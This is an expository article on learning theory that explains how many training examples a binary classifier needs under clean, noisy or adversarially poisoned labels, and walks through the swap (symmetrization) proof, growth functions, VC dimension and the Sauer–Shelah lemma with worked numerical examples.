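# How many examples a classifier needs when labels are noisy or adversarially corrupted, and how swapping paired samples proves it

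## Learning guarantees and the ways data can be corrupted

A binary classifier is a rule that gives every input one of two labels, 0 or 1, such as legitimate mail or spam. A learning algorithm builds this rule from training examples, which are inputs paired with labels. Learning theory asks how many examples the algorithm needs before its rule will work on inputs outside the training set. The simplest answers assume that every label is correct. In practice, annotators make mistakes, sensors fail, and some people have a reason to corrupt the data, as spammers do with a spam filter. The number of examples needed then depends on the kind of corruption, and for some kinds no number is enough.

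### The probably approximately correct guarantee

The standard form of a learning guarantee goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys its influence. Inputs come from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know, and a target classifier f gives each input its correct label. The learner knows a class C of candidate classifiers and knows that f is in C. It receives n clean examples, each a pair (x, f(x)) with x drawn independently from D, and outputs a classifier h. The clean error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh input x from D.

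An algorithm learns C in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense from n examples if, for every distribution D and every target f in C, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a classifier with clean error at most ε. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which such an algorithm exists.

ε generally cannot be zero because a finite sample may miss rare inputs, and δ generally cannot be zero because an unlucky draw may produce a sample that looks nothing like D. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the two numbers with a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. If a rule that is right 80% of the time is good enough, then ε = 0.2. If the customs service wants to be 98% sure that one training period yields such a rule, then δ = 0.02, so among a hundred officials who train this way, about two at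 most should end up with a rule that is right less than 80% of the time.

The definition allows any distribution D, but it uses the same D for training and testing. Servedio illustrates a change in distribution with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

The problem is called realizable when C contains a classifier that makes no errors, as assumed so far. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, so the labels may follow no rule in C, or no fixed rule at all. The goal is then to do nearly as well as the best classifier in C, which replaces f.

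### Two classes to keep in mind

The first running example is the class of threshold classifiers on a line. Each has a cut-off a and labels a number 1 if it is at least a and 0 otherwise. Two thresholds disagree only between their cut-offs, so the clean error of a learned threshold is the probability that a number drawn from D falls between its cut-off and the true one.

The second is a finite class, the disjunctions over 20 yes/no attributes of the input. A disjunction, such as "attribute 2 or attribute 5", picks some of the attributes and outputs 1 if the input has at least one of them. Each attribute is either included or not, so there are 2^20 disjunctions, a little over a million, counting the empty one that always outputs 0.

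### How many clean examples a finite class needs

With clean data and a finite class there is an obvious method: output any classifier in C that agrees with all n examples. At least one does, namely f. The method meets the PAC guarantee as soon as

n ≥ ln(|C|/δ) / ε,

where |C| is the number of classifiers in C. Angluin and Laird give the short proof, for an algorithm they credit to Blumer and colleagues. A classifier with clean error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and therefore with all n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn) ≤ δ/|C|. There are fewer than |C| such bad classifiers, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is below δ.

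The second step uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even when the events are dependent. Here they are heavily dependent, because the same n examples test every classifier, and two disjunctions that differ in a single attribute will usually both pass or both fail. The union bound ignores this overlap, so it overestimates the probability that at least one event happens.

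For the disjunctions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 370 examples to choose safely among a million rules. Doubling the size of the class adds about 14 examples, and making δ ten times smaller adds about 46. The tolerance ε has a larger effect, since halving it doubles the sample. For thresholds, the formula gives no finite sample size because there are infinitely many cut-offs, which makes |C| infinite. We can instead count the different labelings that a class can produce on a set of points.

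### When no classifier fits the sample

One wrong label can make the method of looking for perfect agreement fail. Suppose an input has none of the 20 attributes but arrives with label 1. Every disjunction gives it label 0, so no rule in the class agrees with the sample, and the algorithm has nothing to output. With thresholds, a wrong label can also go undetected. Let the training inputs be the numbers 1 to 10, with a true cut-off between 5 and 6. If the label of 9 is wrong, no threshold fits, so the learner can tell that something is off, but if the label of 6 is wrong, a cut-off between 6 and 7 fits perfectly and the learner has no sign of the error.

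The usual remedy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a classifier in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample, even if that number is not zero. On clean realizable data, this means finding a classifier that agrees with every label. On corrupted data, a classifier's noisy error can differ from its clean error. The noisy error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from the label y when the example (x, y) comes from the noisy source. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this the disagreement rate and reserves "risk" for clean error. The target classifier has zero clean error, but its noisy error is positive whenever the source produces wrong labels. A learner can only measure mistakes against the labels it has, but the guarantee is about clean error, which is measured against the correct labels.

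Because even the target now makes mistakes on the training data, the learner has to compare mistake rates. The standard tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent random quantities between 0 and 1. The probability that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The bound is e^(−2nt²) for deviations in one chosen direction. To apply this to a classifier, let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier makes a mistake on the i-th example and 0 otherwise. The average is then the mistake rate on the sample, and its expected value is the true error rate on the source of the examples.

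Estimating error rates takes far more data than ruling out classifiers that make any mistake on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,060 examples are enough to estimate a single classifier's error rate to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Doing this for all 2^20 disjunctions at once takes 3,833 examples, because the union bound allows each disjunction a failure probability of only 0.01/2^20. That is about ten times the 370 examples needed for the perfect-agreement method, because the sample size now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

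Hoeffding's inequality requires the classifier to be fixed before the sample is drawn. ERM uses the sample to choose its classifier, so a proof about ERM has to cover every classifier in the class. The inequality also requires the examples to be independent, and many kinds of corruption make them dependent.

### Noise and poisoning

Research on corrupted examples began almost as early as PAC learning itself, with a worst-case model. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) allowed an adversary to supply some of the examples. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced a much milder model in which labels flip at random. Most later models are either between these two in severity or more severe than Valiant's.

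Diochnos sorts types of data corruption by how the corrupted examples are chosen. With noise, something like a coin toss decides whether each example may be corrupted as it arrives. With poisoning, an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a limit fixed beforehand. The distinction matters even when the amount of corruption is the same. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.50, and 5% of the labels may be wrong. About 40 inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.54. Random flips change the labels of about two of them, and the other 38 still show where the boundary is. An adversary allowed 50 flips can change all 40, making the sample consistent with a true threshold of 0.54.

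The names in the literature do not follow this distinction. For example, "nasty noise" is poisoning in Diochnos's sense, as he points out. In the table, η is a probability per example when the corrupted positions are random, and a fraction of the sample when the adversary chooses them.

| Model | Who picks the corrupted positions | What may change | What the corrupter sees | Do the examples stay independent? |
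|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The label, which always flips | Nothing; there is no adversary | Yes |
| Massart noise | Chance, with a probability η(x) that varies with the input but never exceeds a bound below 1/2 | The label, which always flips | Nothing; only the flip rate depends on the input | Yes |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The label, if the adversary wishes | Earlier examples and its own earlier choices | Not in general |
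| Label-flipping budget | The adversary, up to a fraction η of the sample | Labels only | The whole clean sample | No |
| Malicious noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The whole example | The target, D, the learner's current state and earlier examples, but no future draws | Not in general |
| Nasty noise | The adversary; the number of positions follows the count of heads in n tosses of a coin with bias η | The whole example | The whole clean sample | No |
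| Correctly labelled insertions | Nobody; all clean examples stay, and the adversary adds more | New inputs, with correct labels | The whole clean sample, the target, C and D | No |
| Attacks aimed at one test point | The adversary, up to a fraction η of the sample | Whole training examples | The whole clean sample and the test example | No; the sample also depends on the test example |
| Arbitrary test examples | The adversary, who chooses every test input | Test inputs only; labels still follow f | The training sample, f, h, D and the learning algorithm | Training examples yes, test examples no |

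Random classification noise suits a situation where a reliable process selects the inputs and a separate, error-prone one labels them. Angluin and Laird caution that it does not fit a noisy transmission line, which may also garble the inputs and so change their distribution. They keep the flip probability η below 1/2 because at 1/2 the labels carry no information about f. Massart noise lets the flip probability vary from input to input, as long as it stays below a common bound. This allows for a human expert who makes more mistakes on harder inputs, perhaps those near the boundary between the classes. In both models, the corruption is not strategic, and each example is corrupted independently of the others.

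Under malicious classification noise, a coin toss still determines whether each label can be corrupted, but when it comes up heads, the adversary chooses whether to flip the label. That choice can depend on what came earlier in the sample, so the examples are no longer independent. With a label-flipping budget, there is no coin toss, and the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which labels to flip, up to the budget, to do the most damage. Diochnos notes that some authors call a model of this kind nasty classification noise.

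In Valiant's 1985 model, now called malicious noise, the learner receives a clean example with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary replaces the example with any input and label it chooses. Kearns and Li defend this harsh assumption in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* by arguing that hardware faults may be rare but can corrupt data in ways that no simple random model describes. Their adversary has unlimited computing power but does not know future draws.

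Several versions of this model differ in when the adversary acts. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "strong" malicious adversary, who sees the complete clean sample and all the coin tosses before filling the positions that came up heads. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced nasty noise, which also lets the adversary choose the positions. In Blanc and colleagues' formulation of nasty noise, the number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in malicious noise. The adversary may let that number depend on the sample, provided that its overall distribution stays binomial. For large samples, this differs little from allowing a fixed number of replacements, ηn. With 10,000 examples, the chance that replacements exceed ηn by 200 or more is under 0.04%,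 by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

In all the models so far, the corruption affects only the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must still achieve clean error at most ε on fresh inputs from D.

The same goal applies to correctly labelled insertions, a model from *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026). An adversary looks at n clean examples, adds as many further inputs as the model allows, labels them all correctly, and shuffles the combined sample. This counts as corruption because the added inputs can depend on the clean ones, so the combined sample no longer consists of independent draws. Larsen and colleagues have in mind data curation, where practitioners select extra data after looking at what they already have.

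The last two models define success differently. In an attack aimed at one test point, the adversary sees the training sample and the test example, then alters up to a fraction η of the sample to make the learner mislabel that example. The learner succeeds if it labels the example correctly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues give the example of a business that plants fake likes and comments so that a recommendation system shows its content to particular users, with no interest in degrading the system for anyone else. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had introduced such attacks to the PAC framework in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021).

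*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies arbitrary test examples. The learner trains h on n clean examples, and an adversary who knows h then picks all the test inputs, though f still determines their correct labels. If h errs on even one input, a spammer can send that input repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner look at the unlabelled test inputs and decline to classify some of them. They count mistakes only on the inputs it classifies, and separately limit how often it may decline ordinary inputs from D.

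## The swap argument when the classifier makes no training mistakes

A union bound over classifiers gives no sample size for an infinite class such as the thresholds. The standard argument instead applies the union bound to labelings of a finite set of points, using an imagined second sample and coin flips. We assume throughout that every label is correct and that the learner outputs a classifier with no mistakes on its n training examples.

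### Why the union bound fails for an infinite class

Let D be uniform between 0 and 1, with a true threshold of 0.50, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000. A threshold at 0.60 is wrong on one input in ten, so it classifies all the examples correctly with probability 0.9^1000. That is tiny, but each of the infinitely many thresholds between 0.55 and 0.60 has at least that probability of doing the same, so their probabilities add up to infinity. Ngo (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick*, calls the union bound "useless" for such a class.

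A threshold above 0.55 can agree with the sample only if no example falls between 0.50 and 0.55, and a threshold below 0.45 only if none falls between 0.45 and 0.50. The probability that any threshold with clean error above 0.05 agrees with the sample is therefore at most 2 × 0.95^1000, or about 10^−22. The union bound adds a separate probability for each of these infinitely many thresholds, even though all those on the same side need the same interval to be empty.

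This shortcut depends on the order of the numbers on a line, and most classes have no such order. A more general approach is to count labelings of the training inputs instead of classifiers. Thresholds, for example, produce only n + 1 labelings of n training inputs, because a cut-off moving along the line passes the inputs one at a time. This count alone is not enough, because the labeling of the training inputs does not determine the clean error. All the surviving classifiers label the sample correctly, but some may still be bad on other inputs. Picking one representative for each labeling does not help either, because the choice depends on the sample, and the bound (1 − ε)^n holds only for a classifier fixed before the draw.

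Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989) point out in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that if the class contains every function, then for any finite sample it contains one that fits the sample perfectly and is as inaccurate as we like on all other inputs. Any proof therefore has to use some limit on the class.

### Replacing the clean error with a second sample

Imagine a second sample of n examples, drawn independently from D and labelled by f. The learner never receives it. It plays the part of a test set, and it exists only in the proof. Schapire and Bhaskara (2008), in *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course on machine learning theory, compare two events:

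- B: some classifier in C agrees with the whole training sample but has clean error above ε.
- B′: some classifier in C agrees with the whole training sample but makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the second sample.

A learning guarantee must make the event B unlikely. B involves the clean error, which depends on all possible inputs, while B′ depends on only 2n points. The second-sample lemma shows that P(B) ≤ 2P(B′) if n ≥ 8/ε.

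To see why, suppose B happens, and pick one classifier h that agrees with the training sample and has clean error p > ε. The classifier h depends on the training sample, but the second sample is independent of both. So h misclassifies each of the second sample's n examples independently with probability p, and its number of mistakes has mean pn and variance p(1 − p)n.

If h makes fewer than εn/2 mistakes, the count falls short of its mean by more than pn/2. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most its variance divided by t². Here this gives

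p(1 − p)n / (pn/2)² < 4/(pn) < 4/(εn),

which is at most 1/2 when n ≥ 8/ε. So whenever B happens, B′ also happens with probability at least 1/2. It follows that P(B′) ≥ P(B)/2, which is the lemma.

The factor 2 accounts for second samples on which a bad classifier happens to make fewer than εn/2 mistakes. The threshold is εn/2 rather than εn to allow for chance variation. If it were εn, a classifier with clean error barely above ε would fall short of it about half the time.

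Chebyshev's inequality is loose here. For ε = 0.05 and n = 160, a classifier with clean error 0.05 makes 8 mistakes on average. The probability that it makes fewer than 4 is about 4%, but the inequality only guarantees that it is at most 50%. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) used the exact binomial formula for small n to reduce the condition to n ≥ 2/ε. For n below 2/ε, the bound at the end of the proof is greater than 1 and holds trivially, so the condition can be dropped.

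### Why swapping is harmless

We pair the i-th example of the training sample with the i-th example of the second sample and flip a fair coin for each pair. If the coin lands heads, we swap the two examples, including their labels. If it lands tails, we leave them in place. After the swaps, the 2n examples have the same joint distribution as before, so the probability of B′ does not change.

This relies on independence in three places. The two examples in a pair are independent draws from the same D, so the pair is equally likely to come up in either order. Different pairs are independent of each other, so swapping one pair and not another leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The coins are independent of the examples. They don't need to be fair at this stage, because any way of choosing which pairs to swap works as long as it doesn't depend on the examples.

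The swap argument requires the pairs to be independent of each other, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the inputs are real numbers and a faulty recorder stores every draw twice, so that examples 1 and 2 are identical in both the training sample and the second sample. Swapping pair 1 but not pair 2 leaves two different numbers at the start of the training sample, which the recorder would never produce. The swap has therefore changed the distribution, even though each pair is still symmetric on its own. An adversary who edits the training sample after seeing it also destroys the symmetry, because the edited sample no longer resembles a fresh one.

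B′ refers to *some* classifier in C, not the one the learner picked, because the learner's choice depends on the training sample and a swap could change it. Whether C contains a classifier with no mistakes in one half and many in the other depends only on the points and their positions. Because B′ isn't tied to the learner's choice, the final bound covers every algorithm that outputs a classifier in C with no training mistakes.

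The proof can now split the randomness into two stages. The first stage draws all n pairs and fixes them. The second flips the n coins, which are then the only source of randomness. If B′ has probability at most q over the coin flips for every possible set of fixed pairs, then its overall probability is also at most q.

### One labeling, five pairs and three mistakes

Take a true threshold of 0.50 and a classifier h with its threshold at 0.70. It is wrong on inputs from 0.50 up to 0.70. Suppose the draw gives these five pairs:

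| Pair | Training sample | Second sample | Where h is wrong | Coin that puts the mistake in the second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tails |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.61 | Heads |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 | Nowhere | Either |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tails |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | Nowhere | Either |

The classifier h makes no mistakes on the training sample exactly when coins 1, 2 and 4 come up tails, heads and tails, respectively. The other two coins can land either way, so 4 of the 32 equally likely outcomes meet this condition, and the probability is 1/8.

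In general, if h makes k mistakes in k different pairs, they all land in the second sample with probability 2^−k, because the coins are fair and independent. If pair 3 were 0.52 and 0.68 instead, h would be wrong on both, and one of them would land in the training sample whichever way the coin fell. The probability that every mistake lands in the second sample would then be zero, so a pair with two mistakes can only lower the probability being bounded.

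B′ requires at least εn/2 mistakes in the second sample and none in the training sample. For every labeling of the 2n points, the probability that the coin flips satisfy B′ is at most 2^(−εn/2), and it is zero if the labeling has fewer than εn/2 mistakes. This simple count works only because the training sample must contain no mistakes. When some are allowed, the proof has to treat the coins as random plus and minus signs and study their sum.

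### Adding up over the labelings

If two classifiers give the same labels to all 2n frozen points, they make the same mistakes, and every outcome of the coins divides those mistakes between the two samples in the same way. We therefore need to consider only one classifier per labeling. The growth function Π(2n) is the largest number of labelings that C can produce on 2n points, so there are at most Π(2n) classifiers to consider.

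Choosing representatives was not allowed when the training sample was the only source of randomness. It is allowed now, because the choice depends only on the frozen points, and the coins are still to come. The union bound over the representatives gives P(B′) ≤ Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2), and the second-sample lemma doubles this:

P(some classifier in C agrees with the training sample and has clean error above ε) ≤ 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2).

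This is the true-error bound, and it holds for every distribution D and every target f in C. The proof needs the number of possible patterns of mistakes, whereas Π counts patterns of labels. Blumer and colleagues check that these numbers are equal. Flipping a labeling at the points where f outputs 1 gives its pattern of mistakes, and different labelings remain different after the same flips.

If the quantity of interest is the number of mistakes on a second sample and not the clean error, the first step is unnecessary. There is then no factor 2, no halving of ε and no condition on n. The swap argument applied to εn mistakes gives the two-sample bound:

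P(some classifier in C makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn on the second) ≤ Π(2n)·2^(−εn).

Goldwasser and colleagues use this form of the argument with a second sample that represents real test inputs. They apply it to functions that output 1 on the inputs a classifier declines to label. If the classifier declines none of the training inputs, the bound limits how many ordinary test inputs it can decline.

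For thresholds, Π(2n) = 2n + 1. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the clean-error bound is 2 × 2,001 × 2^−25, or about 0.00012. The direct calculation for the uniform distribution gave about 10^−22, so the general bound is very loose here. It is still small enough to be useful, and its proof doesn't rely on the order of points on the line. The guarantee for clean error is weaker than the one for error on a second sample. If we set each bound equal to δ = 0.01, then with 99% probability a threshold that fits 1,000 training examples is wrong on at most 1.8% of a second sample of the same size, while its clean error is only guaranteed to be at most 3.7%.

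For a finite class, the direct union bound from earlier needs fewer examples. The 2^20 disjunctions can produce at most 2^20 labelings, however many points there are. With this number, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the true-error bound gives a sample size of 1,106, compared with 370 from the direct union bound. Most of the difference comes from the exponent, since 2^(−εn/2) is roughly e^(−0.35εn), whereas the direct union bound has e^(−εn).

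At the other extreme, a class that can label any set of points in every possible way has Π(2n) = 2^(2n). This grows faster than 2^(−εn/2) shrinks, so the bound is never below 1. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on how quickly Π grows.

### Swaps and full permutations

Many versions of the proof rearrange the 2n points more thoroughly. In their course notes, *TTIC 31290*, Blum and Sharma (2025) draw all 2n points together and split them at random into two halves. Blumer and colleagues average over all (2n)! orderings, which is equivalent because only the half in which a point lands matters.

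In the example with three mistakes, suppose we reshuffle all ten points freely. The three mistakes must all land among the last five places. The first does so with probability 5/10, the next with 4/9 and the last with 3/8, so all three do so with probability 1/12, compared with 1/8 for swaps.

A full reshuffle gives a lower probability than the swaps alone because the swap calculation started with the mistakes in different pairs, which is the worst case for the bound. A full reshuffle is the same as pairing the points at random and then swapping at random within pairs. Three mistakes among ten points land in three different pairs with probability 8/9 × 6/8 = 2/3. When they do, the swaps leave no mistakes in the training sample with probability 1/8. Otherwise they cannot, so the overall probability is 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/12.

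For k mistakes, a reshuffle sends all of them to the second half with probability

(n/2n) × ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) × … × ((n − k + 1)/(2n − k + 1)).

No factor exceeds 1/2, so the product is at most 2^−k. Reshuffling gives only a slightly smaller probability than swapping when mistakes are a small share of the points. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, the reshuffle probability is about 0.53 times 2^−50, a smaller reduction than one extra mistake would give in the swap proof. Blumer and colleagues and Blum and Sharma all round the reshuffle probability up to 2^−k, so they get the same bound as the swap proof.

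The swap argument requires only that swapping the examples within any of the pairs leaves the joint distribution unchanged, whereas an argument using arbitrary permutations requires all 2n examples to be exchangeable. Suppose the input distribution drifts during data collection, so that the i-th training example and the i-th example of the second sample both come from a distribution Dᵢ. If all the draws are independent, swapping these two examples does not change the joint distribution, and the proof still holds with the clean error averaged over D₁, …, Dₙ. A full permutation could move an example from the end of the collection period to the beginning, which would change the joint distribution.

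The advantage of permutations is that the two samples can differ in size. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues make the second sample much larger than the training sample. In the threshold example, with 1,000 training examples and ε = 0.05, the second sample could have 9,000 points. A classifier with clean error above 0.05 then makes more than 450 mistakes on it on average, and more than 420 with probability above 1/2, by Chebyshev's inequality. A random reshuffle of all 10,000 points leaves all of these more than 420 mistakes out of the training sample with probability at most 0.9^420. Thresholds can label the 10,000 points in 10,001 ways, so the bound becomes 2 × 10,001 × 0.9^420, or about 10^−15, compared with 0.00012 for samples of equal size.

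The larger second sample estimates the clean error more accurately, so the proof no longer has to replace ε with ε/2. A larger sample can also be labeled in more ways, but this increases the bound only a little by comparison. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues choose the size of the second sample to suit the class, and for ε = 0.05 their sample sizes are less than a quarter of those in an earlier bound by David Haussler. The learner still sees only the training sample, so the improvement comes entirely from the proof.

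### A technical condition on the class

The proof assigns a probability to the event that at least one classifier in C behaves in a certain way. For an infinite class, such an event may not have a probability. Blumer and colleagues call a class "well behaved" if the events in the proof have probabilities, and they give an example in which the theorem fails without this condition.

The example orders the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many others before it. Such an order exists under the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. Each classifier in the class outputs 0 before some point in this order and 1 from that point onwards. The class also contains the target, which always outputs 0. On any n points, the class produces only n + 1 labelings, just as ordinary thresholds do.

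Let D be uniform. For any sample, a learner can output a classifier that switches to 1 just after the last training input in the unusual order. This classifier agrees with every example, but it outputs 1 on all but countably many numbers. A countable set has probability zero under D, so the classifier's clean error is 1 for every sample size.

The proof fails at the swap step. With one training input x and one second-sample input x′, some classifier is right on x and wrong on x′ exactly when x′ comes later in the unusual order. Fixing x suggests that this event has probability 1, because almost every x′ comes later than x, but fixing x′ suggests 0, because almost every x comes later than x′. The event has no well-defined probability, so the claim that a swap leaves its probability unchanged has no meaning.

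This hardly matters in practice. Blumer and colleagues expect virtually every class used in machine learning to be well behaved. Ordinary thresholds are well behaved because the rational cut-offs are countable and can approximate every other cut-off.

### Where the argument comes from

The use of a second sample goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow. They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (1968), and published the full proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

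In probability theory, the share of trials in which a single event occurs approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, using the same sample for all of them. The learning problem is the special case in which each classifier has one event, which occurs when the classifier disagrees with f on a random input.

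The 1971 proof already has the main parts: two half-samples, a lemma with the factor 2, the growth function and a union bound over what the class can do on 2n points. It averages over all (2n)! permutations and does not use swaps. For n ≥ 2/ε², it shows that the probability of any event in the class having a frequency more than ε away from its probability is at most

4Π(2n)·e^(−ε²n/8).

This bound covers classifiers with any number of training mistakes, but its exponent scales with ε². For ε = 0.05, the exponent in the zero-mistake bound grows about 55 times as fast with n as this one.

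The sharper form came through computational geometry. In 1987, David Haussler and Emo Welzl used a simplified version of the argument to show that a random set of points is likely to hit every large region in a suitable family. For learning, each region is the set of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with f. If the training sample hits all the large regions, every bad classifier makes at least one training mistake. Blumer and colleagues, including Haussler, extended the geometric result to arbitrary distributions and used it to prove the bound 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2) for Valiant's learning model.

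Parts of the argument now exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. FLT_Proofs' *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure* contains the 1971-style bound, 4Π(2n)·e^(−ε²n/8), under the slightly weaker condition n ≥ 2 ln 2/ε² and with an explicit requirement that the class be well behaved. It does not include the zero-mistake bound, but one of its lemmas covers the step that swaps and permutations have in common. The lemma applies to any finite collection of rearrangements that each leave the joint distribution unchanged. If, for every fixed set of points, at most a fraction q of the rearrangements produce an event, that event has probability at most q.

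## Counting the labelings a class can produce, and solving for the sample size

The swap argument showed that the probability that some classifier in C fits the training sample but has clean error above ε is at most 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2). The VC dimension of C determines whether the growth function Π grows slowly enough for this bound to be useful.

### The growth function and the VC dimension

For thresholds, the largest number of labelings of m inputs is Π(m) = m + 1. An interval classifier outputs 1 between two cut-offs and 0 elsewhere, so on m inputs in increasing order, any 1s form one unbroken run. There are m(m + 1)/2 possible runs, plus the labeling with no 1s, so Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1. Of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten inputs, thresholds can produce 11 and intervals 56.

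A class shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labeling of them. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter any single input but no pair, because no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Intervals have d = 2, because they shatter any pair but cannot label three increasing inputs 1, 0, 1. The disjunctions over 20 attributes have d = 20. They shatter the 20 inputs that have exactly one attribute each, but there are only 2^20 disjunctions, too few to produce all 2^21 labelings of 21 inputs. If a class shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

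### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Up to m = d, the growth function is 2^m. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it from there on: a class with VC dimension d produces at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

labelings of m inputs, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of m. For fixed d this is a polynomial in m of degree d. There is nothing in between: a growth function either equals 2^m for every m or is eventually below a polynomial. Thresholds and intervals both reach the limit exactly.

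A slightly stronger claim has a short proof by induction. Any non-empty collection F of labelings of m inputs shatters at least as many subsets of those inputs as it has labelings, if we count the empty set as shattered. A single labeling shatters the empty set, so the claim holds for collections of size one. If F is larger, two of its labelings differ on some input x, and we split F into the labelings that give x the label 0 and those that give it the label 1. We assume the claim holds for these two smaller collections. Neither shatters a set that contains x, since all its labelings agree on x. If only one of them shatters a set A, then F shatters A too. If both do, then F shatters both A and A with x added. F therefore shatters at least as many sets as the two smaller collections do in total, which is at least the number of labelings in F.

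A class with VC dimension d shatters no set of more than d inputs. The sum in the lemma is the number of subsets with at most d inputs, so the class cannot have more labelings than that. For instance, thresholds on three inputs produce four labelings (000, 001, 011 and 111) and shatter four sets (the empty set and the three single inputs).

A simpler expression is easier to work with. For m ≥ d, multiply each term C(m,k) by (m/d)^(d−k), which is at least 1. The sum is then at most

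(m/d)^d · Σ C(m,k)(d/m)^k ≤ (m/d)^d · (1 + d/m)^m ≤ (em/d)^d.

The middle step extends the sum to all k up to m and applies the binomial theorem. The last step uses 1 + x ≤ e^x. Setting m = 2n gives Π(2n) ≤ (2en/d)^d.

### Mistakes against any fixed labels

The swap proof counts patterns of mistakes. On clean data there are as many patterns as labelings, and the same is true for any fixed labels, including labels that no classifier in C produces. Suppose four inputs in increasing order have the noisy labels 0, 1, 0, 1. Thresholds can label them 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 or 1111. If we write 1 for a mistake, the patterns of mistakes are 0101, 0100, 0110, 0010 and 1010. The five labelings give five different patterns, by the flipping argument from the swap proof. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) use the same fact for clean labels, where the sets on which classifiers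 in C disagree with f have the same VC dimension as C.

Noise therefore doesn't change the count, but it does remove the pattern 0000 from this list, so no threshold fits the sample. The labels must also stay the same for every outcome of the coin flips in the swap argument. If an adversary chooses labels based on which points end up in the training sample, different outcomes can have different patterns, and one count no longer covers them all.

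### Classes built from several classifiers

Some algorithms combine several classifiers from C, and the proof then has to count the patterns of the combination. Goldwasser and colleagues need this for the region where T + 1 classifiers all give the same label. Once we know how each classifier labels the 2n points, we know which points lie in the region. Each classifier has at most (2n)^d labelings, a rougher bound than (2en/d)^d, so the region has at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns. (With d = 1 a single classifier can have 2n + 1 labelings, but the order of the classifiers is irrelevant, and for two or more of them the bound still holds.)

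Combining T + 1 classifiers multiplies d by T + 1 in the bound. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rough count gives a sample size of 2,573 for one classifier and 8,543 for the agreement region of three. The true count can be much smaller. For example, threshold classifiers all agree except between the lowest and highest cut-offs, so their agreement region produces only as many patterns as intervals do, however large T is.

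### An inequality with n on both sides

To turn the swap bound into a sample size for ERM, we require 2(2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

n ≥ (2/ε) · [log₂(2/δ) + d·log₂(2en/d)].

The unknown n appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a logarithm, so repeated substitution soon settles. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition is

n ≥ 20 · [5.32 + 10·log₂(0.5437n)].

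At a first guess of n = 1,000, the logarithm is 9.087 and the right side is 20 × 96.19, or about 1,924. Substituting 1,924 for n gives 2,113, and repeating the substitution gives 2,140 and then 2,144. At n = 2,144 the logarithm is 10.187 and the right side is 20 × (5.32 + 101.87) = 2,143.8, so the condition holds, but it fails at n = 2,143. The left side grows faster than the right once n exceeds about 289, so every sample larger than 2,144 also works.

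At this sample size, the 4,288 points have 2^4288 possible labelings, and the class produces at most about 2^102 of them. Using the exact Sauer–Shelah sum instead of the simpler bound (em/d)^d would reduce the sample size only slightly, from 2,144 to 2,075. Doubling d raises the sample size to 4,165, and halving ε raises it to 4,747. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 77 examples.

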